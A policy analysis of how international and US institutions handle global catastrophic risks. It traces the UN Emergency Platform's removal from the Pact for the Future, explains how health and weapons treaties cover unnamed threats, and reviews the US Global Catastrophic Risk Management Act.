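Guterres gave the details in a United Nations policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). He wanted the platform to be "agnostic as to the type of crisis", because nobody knows which kind will come next. He defined a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant proportion of the world's population and has secondary effects in several sectors. He counted at least two so far this century, COVID-19 and the 2022 rise in the cost of living, which affected more than a billion people through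 food, energy and finance. An event can therefore qualify even if it is much less severe than a global catastrophe.

The brief's illustrative list of future shocks covers climatic or environmental disasters, pandemics, the accidental or deliberate release of a biological agent, interruptions to the flow of goods, people or money, attacks in cyberspace, and major events in outer space. The last entry is "unforeseen risks". Neither nuclear war nor AI is on the list, although an AI system that disabled computer networks would presumably fit under cyberspace.

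The Secretary-General would decide when to convene a platform. He would first consult the president of the General Assembly, the relevant national authorities or regional organisations, the agencies already responsible for that kind of crisis and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. He would consider how severe the crisis was, how far it reached, how many sectors it involved and whether an existing body could cope. The brief sets no numerical thresholds.

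The Secretary-General would then invite willing governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies, charities and academics. Participants would have to make commitments, such as money or a significant change of policy, and accept that others would hold them to account. Agencies would lend staff from a list prepared in advance, and existing budgets would cover the first costs. Each platform would run for a fixed period, which the Secretary-General could extend, and he would report to the General Assembly while it lasted. No platform would be permanent or able to give orders to a state.

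Guterres had already done something similar without special permission. In April 2022 he set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, with six heads of state or government as its champions, and the General Assembly welcomed it the following month. In 2023 he wanted a standing authority to do this "automatically", which meant governments would be agreeing in advance to let him convene them over crises that nobody could yet describe.

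It is hard to say how much the platform would have reduced risk. It would have started work only after a shock had begun, so it could have helped with response and resilience but not with prevention. In Guterres's account of COVID-19, international schemes for sharing vaccines started quickly, but distribution still became political and uneven, which is not very encouraging about what meetings can achieve. A platform might have put more pressure on the governments that were hoarding doses, but it would have had no vaccines of its own to send.

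### What governments asked for

According to Guterres, governments viewed the proposal positively when they discussed it in 2022. They asked him to clarify what would trigger a platform, who would belong to it, who would pay for it and how broad its scope would be. They also did not want it to duplicate existing UN work.

*Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) contains a fuller list of objections. Peter Hoffman, a UN scholar at the New School in New York, supported the platform, and the Global Challenges Foundation funded his study.

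Several objections concerned the general definition. Some critics wanted fixed numerical triggers so that nobody could make the decision for political reasons, but Guterres thought numbers could mislead. Others doubted that one plan could suit a financial crash, a famine and a situation in which people needed armed protection. Hoffman expected some developing countries to argue that only a crisis that hurt rich countries would count as global. A debt crisis, for example, can do severe damage across the poorer half of the world without much affecting the richer half.

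A second group of objections concerned authority. Some developing countries insisted that the platform must not be used to interfere in their internal affairs. Other critics thought the Secretary-General either already had the authority he needed or could get it only if governments amended the UN Charter. Some also worried that a temporary emergency might never end.

Critics also pointed out that a platform without new funds might change little. Some members of the G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, wanted whoever caused a shock to pay more towards the response. That demand is awkward for a mechanism designed to work regardless of cause, because charging large polluters for a climate disaster requires identifying it as one.

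### A "power grab" or a "force multiplier"

The sharpest public attack came from Brett Schaefer, then a research fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In *The U.N.'s Latest Proposals Would Undermine U.S. Sovereignty* (2023), he called Guterres's plans for the coming summit a "stunning attempted power grab". The platform was among the proposals that worried him most. He warned that "emergency powers are hard to give up once grasped" and objected that the Secretary-General could convene the platform without consulting every government, press participants to make commitments and then extend it on his own decision.

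In a reply for the Stimson Center, a Washington international security think tank, Hoffman and his colleague Richard Ponzio called the platform a "force multiplier". They pointed out that taking part would be voluntary, no decision would be legally binding, and Guterres had asked for neither a permanent body nor new resources. The Charter already lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Security Council, and nobody thinks this has weakened governments.

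Hoffman and Ponzio were right about legal powers, and Schaefer himself accepted that the summit's agreement would have no legal force. He feared political pressure on future American presidents. The platform was designed to apply pressure, since one of its aims was to overcome "obstacles or bottlenecks" to an effective response, and some of those obstacles would be reluctant governments. Whether that pressure is an abuse or the platform's purpose depends on how much one trusts the UN.

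Schaefer's argument about the end date was stronger, because under the brief the Secretary-General alone could extend a platform. Hoffman and Ponzio conceded that this needed more thought, but they expected the contributors to decide in practice, presumably because a platform could do very little once they had all left.

The Federalist's *The U.N. Is Planning To Seize Global Emergency Powers With Biden's Support* (2023), an article in a conservative online magazine, also criticized the vague trigger, saying a global shock would be "whatever the U.N.'s leadership says it is". This is fairly accurate, because one official would decide without a fixed threshold, though he would have to consult others first. All he could then do was call a meeting. The two worries are connected, because a loose definition is alarming mainly when someone has the power to act on it.

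### How the authority disappeared from the text

Guterres hoped governments would grant the authority in the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement they planned to adopt at a summit in New York in September 2024. Germany and Namibia led the drafting and aimed for consensus, so they put late drafts under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline.

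Hoffman reproduces the relevant passages from January to August. The July draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) and the later versions complete the sequence.

| Draft | What the Secretary-General should do | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Develop protocols and convene an Emergency Platform when a large shock hits several regions | Platform must respect sovereignty and not become a standing body |
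| 14 May | Convene "emergency platforms" and develop protocols for them | A separate platform for each crisis; first full definition of a complex global shock |
| 17 July | Develop protocols, with criteria for starting and ending platforms | "National ownership and consent"; no interference with the Security Council |
| 27 August | Present protocols for governments to consider | An armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock |
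| 13 September | "Consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response "within existing authorities" | No platforms and no protocols |
| 22 September (adopted) | The same as on 13 September | None of substance |

The proposal grew stronger between January and May, then weaker. In the January draft, governments only encouraged Guterres to convene a platform, and in the May draft they requested it. In July they asked for a set of rules instead, and in August for rules that they could still reject. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports in *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024) that the August draft still failed its silence procedure, meaning that at least one government objected.

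On 13 September, Philemon Yang (2024), the president of the General Assembly, circulated another draft and gave governments until five o'clock on the 16th to object. That version of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) replaced the platforms with a request. The request appears almost unchanged as Action 54 of *The Pact for the Future* (2024), the text governments adopted at the summit.

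Governments kept the general label and most of its scope, but removed the work that was supposed to go with them. The drafters narrowed the definition in July by requiring a shock to affect a significant proportion of countries as well as of people. A famine confined to India and China could threaten more than a third of humanity and still not qualify, since it would involve only two countries. The clause on armed conflict narrowed the definition again in August, although a war whose effects spread to several sectors might still qualify. Otherwise Action 54 leaves the cause of a shock as open as Guterres's brief did, and it doesn't even list examples.

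### Who wanted it gone?

Published accounts of the talks do not establish which governments had the platforms removed between 27 August and 13 September. Hoffman, who finished his study shortly before they were removed, identified the G77 countries and China as the strongest critics, and Western and Northern European countries as the most vocal supporters. He did not think any of the critics were entirely dismissive, and he was confident that governments would agree on some kind of mechanism.

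His forecast proved wrong within weeks, possibly because he based it on the general mood. By his account, most governments did value the idea, but when negotiators need consensus, the objections of the few willing to hold up a deal matter more than the majority's support.

The clearest report of named opponents dates from after the cut. According to Lynch (2024), in *UNGA 79 special edition*, a newsletter from the development news site Devex, Pakistan objected to five provisions on behalf of the Like-Minded Group, including the one on global shocks. Global Policy UN Watch's *Down to the wire* (2024) lists 16 members of this group, including China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Russia, but it mentions only three disputed paragraphs, none of them on global shocks. Those three covered shared responsibilities for development, sovereign debt and climate finance. If Lynch is right, the group was objecting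 to a provision that no longer granted any new authority. Its members may have disliked the open definition itself, or may have seen even a request to "consider approaches" as the first step back towards a platform.

Russia's reasons are better documented. Lynch reports that Russia objected to more than 25 provisions. These included calls for restraint over nuclear weapons and the use of AI in conflict, so naming the threat did not make those provisions acceptable to Russia. On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment saying that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. According to IISD (2024), Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The African Group asked the Assembly to take no action on the amendment, and 143 countries voted to set it aside.

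The objectors lost heavily when there was a vote, but the platform itself never came to one. If a majority had been enough, the platform might well have survived in some form.

American conservatives probably had little to do with the outcome. Schaefer complained that the Biden administration supported Guterres's plans. Three days after the platforms were removed from the draft, Schaefer (2024) still argued against the whole agreement in *The U.S. Must Oppose the U.N. Pact for the Future*, saying that the UN could not manage the responsibilities it already had.

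### What has happened since

Guterres's office is responsible for Action 54. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)* page, which tracks progress, lists two completed steps. Officials set up an internal task team, due by the end of April 2025, and wrote a short paper, due by the end of June, that maps the existing mechanisms, defines concepts and plans how to involve governments. They were again defining terms and preparing consultations four years after the original proposal. The next step was to consult member states in the last quarter of 2025.

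In 2026 governments discussed the Pact mostly as a whole. At a briefing in February, officials reviewed progress and looked ahead to the formal review in 2028 (IISD, 2026). IISD's *Member States Explore Alignment Between UN80, Pact for the Future* (2026) covers an April meeting on how the Pact fits with UN80, Guterres's programme for reforming the UN. Ministers and senior officials reviewed progress again in July, and IISD reports that speakers wanted to judge the Pact by improvements in people's lives, however ambitious its text.

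A shortage of money has become a further obstacle. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) describes an "extreme liquidity crisis" at the UN. A platform that relied on existing budgets and borrowed staff would have been hard to run in those conditions.

### AI and climate change at the same summit

AI fared better, at least at first. Governments attached to the Pact a Global Digital Compact whose five objectives include improving the international governance of AI. The Compact covers only non-military uses. Governments also agreed in it to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly established both by resolution in August 2025.

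The press release on that meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, shows why the resolution was easy to accept. The panel's 40 experts would assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI, and the dialogue would give governments a place to discuss policy, but neither could require states to do anything. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, called the outcome balanced and stressed help for developing countries, while Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus. The United States let the resolution through, although it was evidently willing to oppose a text alone, since at the same meeting it cast the only vote against one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

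This consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voted against, so naming AI had not prevented its objections.

The explicit link between climate change and security was cut from the Pact before governments adopted it, according to Devex's *Link between climate and peace cut from UN Pact for the Future*. A coalition of 66 countries had wanted the Pact to call on UN bodies, including the Security Council, to address the effects of climate change on peace and security, and the July draft contained an action on the subject. Devex reports that Russia, Turkey, Brazil and India opposed the link because they thought treating climate change as a security matter might justify responses that threatened countries' sovereignty. They also thought it would draw attention away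 from the main causes of conflict, and that each subject should stay in its own forum.

The Pact still names climate change. Action 52, for example, is about reforming international finance to meet "the urgent challenge of climate change". The opponents accepted such references but did not want to involve the Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force.

### Did states resist the vagueness or the authority?

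The outcomes line up better with the authority on offer than with whether a text named a threat.

| Proposal | Did it name a threat? | Authority involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Platform | No | Secretary-General could convene a response without asking governments each time | Removed |
| Definition of a complex global shock | No | None | Adopted, with limits |
| AI panel and dialogue | Named a technology | Study and discussion | Created by consensus; later vote of 117 to 2 on members |
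| Link between climate and security | Yes | Larger role for UN bodies, including the Security Council | Removed |

Vagueness was probably not the main problem, because governments struck out other text but kept the definition, and did not replace it with a list. Health and weapons treaties with open definitions also suggest that governments can accept a general term even when it carries legal duties. Naming the threat does not seem to be enough to win agreement either, since the climate and security link named one and still fared poorly.

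Vagueness still seems to have mattered, because it made the proposed authority harder to judge. When Guterres convened a group on food, energy and finance in 2022, governments could see what it was for, and they welcomed it. To accept the Emergency Platform, they had to trust him and every later Secretary-General with cases they could not foresee. They asked for criteria, an end date and an exception for armed conflict because they wanted to know what they would be agreeing to. A closed list of threats might have answered some of those questions, but it would not have won over governments that opposed any larger UN role in a crisis.

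The AI track is a poor control for this comparison because it differed from the platform in more than its name and powers. It offered developing countries technical help and a say in how others govern a valuable technology, while the platform came with no new money. Governments also discussed AI largely as a means of development whose risks needed attention, rather than mainly as a source of catastrophe. That approach is closer to the mainstreaming that Baum and Barrett recommend than to threat-specific framing. The consensus of August 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how governments would receive a proposal to prevent an AI disaster.

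Four outcomes from one round of diplomacy are weak evidence, particularly when a handful of governments could block any of them. Two variations on the platform would better test whether governments objected to its vague definition or to the Secretary-General's standing authority. Governments could offer him the same authority for a short list of named hazards, such as pandemics and solar storms, or they could keep the open definition and require a General Assembly vote before each platform. If they accepted the list but refused the vote, that would suggest vagueness was the main obstacle, and the opposite result would point to authority. Requiring a vote would also lose some of the speed that Guterres wanted, since the Assembly's 193 members would have to meet before he could convene a platform.

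## How do treaties cover threats that their texts do not name?

Treaties can cover threats they don't name by describing a threat's effects or what someone means to do with it. Almost every government has accepted a binding duty to report any event that may become an international health emergency, whatever its cause. According to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, 190 states have ratified a ban on biological weapons that names no organisms. Governments would not, however, let the UN Secretary-General convene a response to crises that nobody could yet describe. Lists remain alongside the open wording, mostly where an official has to know quickly whether a rule applies.

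### From three diseases to any emergency

Older health treaties listed the diseases they covered. *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (Fidler, 2005) traces this approach to an 1851 conference in Paris, where European states discussed cholera, plague and yellow fever. The states wanted to keep diseases out without needlessly delaying ships, so they concentrated on those that spread through trade. Later agreements added smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever, but governments had removed all three by 1981. Cholera, plague and yellow fever were still the only diseases on the list when the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted new International Health Regulations in 2005.

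By then, WHO was in practice no longer limiting itself to the listed diseases. Between January 1998 and March 2002, its outbreak network investigated 538 outbreaks of international concern in 132 countries, some of them caused by unlisted diseases such as anthrax and meningitis.

Finding a replacement for the list took ten years. In 1998, WHO initially proposed that governments report syndromes, meaning sets of symptoms, instead of named diseases. Field trials went badly because health workers found syndromes hard to report, and WHO could not attach fixed control rules to a set of symptoms that might have several causes. It then proposed a much wider duty to report every public health risk of urgent international concern. The old regulations did not cover SARS, and governments began to move faster after it spread in 2003.

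WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) define disease as any illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that could do people significant harm. An "event" can be an outbreak or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so a laboratory leak could count before anyone falls ill.

The open definition prevented the drafters from setting in advance the most that a country could do to ships and travellers for each disease. The old list had allowed such limits, and a government that exceeded them was plainly breaking the rules. WHO received the authority to issue recommendations during an emergency, but these are not binding.

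### The dispute over "intentional release"

WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), the draft that the chair of the talks circulated in January 2005, had an Article 45 headed "Information sharing during a suspected intentional release". It would have required a government with evidence that someone had released a biological, chemical or radioactive agent on its territory to give WHO all relevant "public health information, materials and samples", so far as its security and police requirements allowed. The chair put the whole article in brackets to show that it needed more discussion.

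According to Fidler, the United States wanted the article. Brazil and Iran, which spoke for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean members, wanted it deleted. Ten South American countries, including Brazil, argued in a joint paper that a special article had no justification because if a release posed an international health risk, "it would already be provided for". Others feared for WHO's neutrality, since a government might hesitate to report an outbreak if the report could end up before the Security Council. They had some grounds for this, as a UN panel had recommended in December 2004 that WHO's head keep the Council informed during any suspicious outbreak.

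Negotiators settled the matter in May by deleting every mention of intentional release. Article 7 now applies to any "unexpected or unusual public health event" that may become an international emergency, again "irrespective of origin or source", and the government must give WHO all relevant public health information. The new article covers more events than the old one but requires less of the government in each case, because negotiators also removed the duty to hand over materials and samples. They removed the allowance for security and police requirements as well.

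WHO staff still named the threat in the draft resolution for adopting the Regulations by citing an earlier resolution whose title refers to the "deliberate use" of biological and chemical agents. A reference like this reminds readers of the threat but creates no duty.

Governments continued to disagree about what the International Health Regulations required. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Health Regulations (2005)* page reproduces a 2007 exchange in which the United States declared its understanding that states must report potential emergencies arising from natural, accidental or deliberate releases. Iran objected that most countries in the talks had "categorically rejected" this wording, to avoid confusion about their duties and overlap with other organisations, and it refused to treat the American understanding as binding. The claim about most countries is Iran's own, and its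 explanation conflicts with that of the South American countries, who wanted the wording removed because they thought the Regulations already covered such releases.

Diplomats call wording that each side can read in its own way "constructive ambiguity". The usual example is Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which called on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied" in that year's war without specifying whether it meant all of them. The health regulations are closer to generality, in which a broad term clearly covers many things. "Irrespective of origin" includes a deliberate origin on any ordinary reading, and international lawyers start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, turning to the drafting history mainly when that meaning is unclear. Fidler concluded that the Americans were right about the substance, though he was not a detached observer because he had written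 a legal analysis of the draft for WHO. The *International Health Regulations (2005)* page of PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, also includes deliberate release in the regulations' scope.

Some states put on record why they wanted the old words removed. Negotiators may have chosen the new phrase so that everyone could accept the coverage without signing a text about weapons. This is only an inference, but it fits the order of the drafts and the dispute that followed.

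### An unexplained outbreak, step by step

Governments use a flow chart in Annex 2, the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, to decide what to report. Suppose forty people in one city develop severe pneumonia within two weeks and nine of them die. Tests rule out every known cause, and one laboratory suspects that somebody has inserted part of the virus's genome. The table shows how the 2005 version of the chart applies to this invented outbreak.

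| Stage | Rule | The invented outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | Report even one unusual case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS | Tests have ruled out all four |
| Entry to the questions | Assess any other event of potential international concern, including events "of unknown causes or sources" | Enters as an unknown |
| Question 1 | Is the public health impact serious? | Yes, nine of forty patients have died |
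| Question 2 | Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes, nobody can identify the cause |
| Question 3 | Is there a significant risk of international spread? | No answer needed yet |
| Question 4 | Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | No answer needed yet |

Two "yes" answers out of four are enough, so the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. It never has to decide whether someone engineered the virus, which could take investigators months. The suspicion about the genome matters after notification, because the government must keep reporting to WHO its laboratory results and, where possible, the source of the risk.

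Cholera, pneumonic plague and yellow fever, the diseases addressed in 1851, are now on a second list in the annex. Officials must always use the four questions to decide whether to report a case of one of these diseases to WHO.

The short list leaves a health ministry almost no discretion, because a single case of smallpox would be alarming anywhere and debating whether it was "serious" would waste time. For everything else the ministry has to use its judgement, and the questions contain no numbers. A government worried about its tourist season could answer "no" to three of them more or less honestly. In the copy published by Bahrain's Ministry of Health, the chart then ends at "Not notified at this stage", with an instruction to reassess when more is known. Under the fourth question, however, a real prospect that other countries will close their borders counts as a reason to report.

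Governments amended the Regulations in 2024. The text published by the Council of the EU still requires them to assess events with Annex 2 and to notify within 24 hours.

### A weapons ban defined by purpose

The Health Regulations help governments respond to an engineered pathogen after something has gone wrong, while the Biological Weapons Convention is meant to stop anyone from making one as a weapon. States had already given up using biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* page recounts, but could still build and store them. Article I of the Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of "types and quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. This rule is called the general purpose criterion, and NTI traces its wording to a British draft of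 1969.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a peaceful purpose must justify both the type and the quantity of a biological agent that a state holds. According to PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* page, WHO has designated two centres, in the United States and Russia, to hold smallpox virus. Small stocks for research on vaccines and treatments pass both tests, because that research is a peaceful purpose. Tonnes of the virus would fail the quantity test. An organism with no peaceful use would fail the type test, so a state could not lawfully keep any amount of it.

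Neither test depends on the organism's name, so both will apply to a virus designed next year. Genetic engineering hardly existed when the Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and scientists first reported splicing DNA from different organisms later that year. If the drafters had listed the known weapons agents instead, states would have had to amend the treaty for each new one, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

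But officials can count equipment more easily than they can establish its purpose. The Convention also bans equipment designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes, and states disagreed almost immediately about what this covered. Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself, because hardly any equipment is used only for that purpose. The United States objected that no state should decide this alone, and argued that a device's design would show whether it was prohibited. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, comments that few weapons or delivery systems would meet the American criteria. PreventionWeb describes similar grey areas for agents prepared or used in ways that differ from those of past state weapons programmes.

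A state could also sign the treaty and cheat. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, and it ran a large secret weapons programme long after joining. NTI reports that the programme "supposedly" closed in 1992. Clearer wording would hardly have helped, because the programme was illegal on any reading of the treaty and nobody had the right to inspect.

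### Why inspectors and customs officers use lists

A customs officer can check the label on a parcel of freeze-dried bacteria but can't see what the buyer intends to do with it. Since the early 1990s, the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, has therefore kept common lists of pathogens, toxins and related equipment that need an export licence. These lists cover routine shipments. For unlisted goods, members apply a "catch-all" rule based on purpose, which requires a licence if the exporter knows or has been warned that the goods may be used in a weapon.

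Inspection also leads to lists, because a laboratory has to know whether it must declare itself. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a verification protocol between 1995 and 2001, under a mandate that included work on lists of agents and threshold quantities. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the Convention still has no inspectors. The US argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk.

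The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban on toxic chemicals, based on their intended purpose, with schedules naming the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. The schedules expressly do not define what a chemical weapon is. When someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Novichok agents were not on the schedules, but the general ban already made it illegal to use one as a weapon. Member states added them to the schedules in 2019, and the duty to declare them took effect in 2020.

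Lists and threshold quantities work less well for pathogens than for chemicals. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, so a threshold quantity is of little use, and an engineer might give an unlisted microbe the dangerous traits of a listed one. A published list may also show attackers which pathogens to consider first.

Listing specific threats evidently doesn't deter states from joining a treaty when the ban itself is popular. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of named chemicals and an inspection system, and its 193 parties slightly outnumber those of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has open wording. The Biological Weapons Convention still has nearly universal membership, but it also imposes few obligations that anyone can check, so it is hard to know whether governments joined because of the wording or the weak verification. Open wording is often defended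 as a way to attract signatories, and that argument is stronger for the dispute of 2005, when one explicit phrase held up an agreement that governments otherwise wanted.

### The definition missing from the Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement defines a "pandemic emergency" by its effects, without naming any disease and regardless of origin (WHO, 2025). A communicable disease qualifies if it requires rapid international action and is either spreading widely between countries, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or at high risk of doing so. Governments approved the agreement in committee on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology. They formally adopted it the next day.

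The treaty addresses engineered pathogens indirectly. Its preamble refers to the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments' prevention plans are to cover laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, as resources allow.

Other duties concern "pathogens with pandemic potential", a term missing from the agreement's list of definitions. Negotiators are now trying to define it in an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Countries would provide samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025).

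No state can sign the agreement until governments adopt this annex. They were supposed to consider it in May 2026, but WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published in November, gives May 2027 as the new target. An Austrian report, News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), says Brazil's ambassador spoke of considerable progress after two weeks of talks in November.

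Ramakrishnan (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute over the definition in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries. By September, negotiators had provisionally accepted both a list of pathogens that experts would update and a set of risk criteria for new ones. They still disagreed about how to connect these to the general definition, which covers any pathogen able to spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Most developed countries want to connect them with "including", which would make the list and criteria examples. Many developing countries want "comprised of", which would limit the definition to what the list and criteria cover.

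The developing countries say they want a definite scope, and one delegate spoke of "legal certainty" about who owes which benefits. The other side's motives are less certain. Ramakrishnan reports that some developed countries sought access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies without promising medical products in return, but he relies on unnamed delegates, and the one he quotes on this point comes from a developing country. It is plausible that governments want a treaty's wording to limit what they must give but not what they can receive.

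The 2025 vote and the delay since are consistent with the idea that governments easily accept an open definition until a burdensome duty depends on it. The evidence is far from conclusive, because negotiators are also arguing about vaccines, contracts and whether sharing will be a legal obligation at all, and they might have missed the deadline even with a perfect definition.

The choice between "including" and "comprised of" could decide whether the system covers an engineered pathogen. If someone altered a known but unlisted animal virus so that it spread between people, the general definition would cover it under "including". Under "comprised of", the altered virus would have to qualify through the clause on novel pathogens, and in September the words extending that clause to "variants of a known pathogen" were still in brackets.

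## Does a general label keep catastrophic risk out of party politics?

Politicians who disagree about vaccines or AI might still agree to prepare for catastrophes in general. Advocates of general framing can point to the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which both parties supported in 2022 and neither seems to have attacked since. But the Act also cost little, gave the government almost no new power and required nothing of businesses, and laws like that often pass easily whatever their wording.

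### How the Act passed

Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, and Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the bill in June 2022. Each was his party's senior member on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and another senator from each party later co-sponsored it. According to the committee's report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), members approved it by voice vote on 3 August, with six Democrats and four Republicans present. Voice votes are not counted, so there is no record of whether anyone objected.

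The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, covered this bill in a single row of a table. It found that the bill would impose no mandates on businesses or on state, local and tribal governments, require no direct spending, and have an insignificant effect on revenue. It did not estimate what federal agencies would need to spend from their ordinary budgets to carry out the bill.

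Congress then put a revised text into the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 23 December 2022. Members' votes on that act depend mainly on military pay, weapons and bases. According to the U.S. Code, the provisions on catastrophic risk (sections 7302 to 7309) fill about six pages of the statute book. Many members who voted for the act may not have known they were there, so the final votes are almost no evidence of what either party thought about global catastrophic risk.

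### AI in the publicity but not in the law

The Act's list of examples ends with threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies" and does not mention AI. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) includes, as struck-out text, the version that Portman and Peters introduced. That version has the same list, so nobody negotiated the removal of a reference to AI after the bill was introduced.

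The sponsors were open about their interest in AI, however. Their press release, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee as *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, gives "AI systems gone awry" as its first example of a catastrophe, ahead of new diseases. Portman spoke of "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence". The committee's report to the Senate also named AI as a possible emerging risk. Any senator who looked at these documents would have known that the bill was partly about AI, so the general wording cannot have won many votes by concealing this. The committee voted almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few politicians had a position on AI to defend.

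The wording may have helped more with climate change, which divides the parties more sharply than any other risk on the list. The Act refers to "sudden and severe changes to the climate", which leaves out the gradual warming that most climate policy addresses. A Republican could support preparing for such changes without taking a position on coal.

The list also gained importance as the bill moved through Congress. The introduced version directed the president to consult experts on catastrophic risk in general. The U.S. Code now requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult experts on each listed threat, repeating the list's wording. Officials must also produce a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones, but they have to consult experts only on the threats the Act names as examples. This may partly explain why the six threats in the assessment that followed were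 so close to the six in the Act.

### A weaker law than the committee approved

The bill lost much of its institutional weight between the committee and the final text.

| | Bill the committee approved | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the work | The president, supported by a new interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of FEMA |
| Officials involved | More than a dozen departments and agencies, the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve | Most of the same agencies, without those two officials |
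| Assessment of the risks | Within a year, then every ten years | The same |
| Report on whether the government could keep working after a catastrophe | Within 180 days of the assessment | Not required |
| Strategy for meeting people's basic needs | Officials must publish it, though parts may be secret | No duty to publish |

One of the committee's two chairs would have been a senior presidential representative, who could have put pressure on other departments. The Secretary of Homeland Security can ask the Pentagon for help but cannot order it. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary gains no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports.

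Congress also lowered the threshold for a "catastrophic incident", the kind of event the strategy must address. In the introduced bill, such an event had to damage several levels of the country's critical infrastructure badly enough to threaten the civilian population. Under the Act, extraordinary casualties or damage in one area are enough, so a very bad hurricane would qualify. FEMA cannot simply reuse its hurricane plans, because the strategy has to work even if power, transport and hospitals have failed, state governments can barely function, and the armed forces are too busy to help. Few emergency plans assume conditions this severe, and a strategy that worked in them would be useful after a nuclear war or an eruption at Yellowstone.

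### What the government has done so far

The assessment was due by 23 December 2023. According to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, it was published around the end of October 2024, about ten months late. RAND, which wrote it, expected it to inform FEMA's response to the Act. The next assessment is not due until December 2033, when a description of AI written in 2024 will be largely out of date.

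The department must add the strategy to federal emergency plans as an annex. FEMA must test it in a national exercise within a year after that, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. The department must also recommend what else the country should do to prepare. Portman and Peters originally gave the president one year to write the strategy, but the Act sets no deadline for the annex. Neither the exercise nor the report can therefore be overdue until the annex is written.

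As of late 2026, the government does not appear to have published an annex, the results of an exercise or the recommendations, though some of this work may exist unpublished. FEMA has had fewer people to do it. Its staff fell 17 per cent, from 25,134 in fiscal year 2025 to 20,968 in April 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning*. The Act also calls for campaigns to help individuals prepare. FEMA had a division that did this for ordinary disasters, but closed it in September 2025 to save money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026).

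The Act won acceptance easily but has probably reduced very little risk. The assessment is a real achievement, but it won't reduce risk unless a government acts on it, for example by storing food or working to prevent war.

### Trump's order against "all hazards"

On 18 March 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. He gave officials 180 days to review critical infrastructure policy and "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach", and 240 days to propose moving preparedness and disaster response policy away from an all-hazards approach as well.

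The order defines neither term. Roughly, a county that takes an all-hazards approach might buy a radio network and train more staff, because it will need both in a flood, a fire or an epidemic. A county that takes a risk-informed approach would estimate how likely each hazard is and how much damage it would do, and might find that a levee prevents more loss for the same money. The approaches are compatible. Baum and Barrett's scoring method, for example, is risk-informed and sometimes favours general measures. Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee describe FEMA's existing mission under federal law as protecting the country from all hazards through a "risk-based" system.

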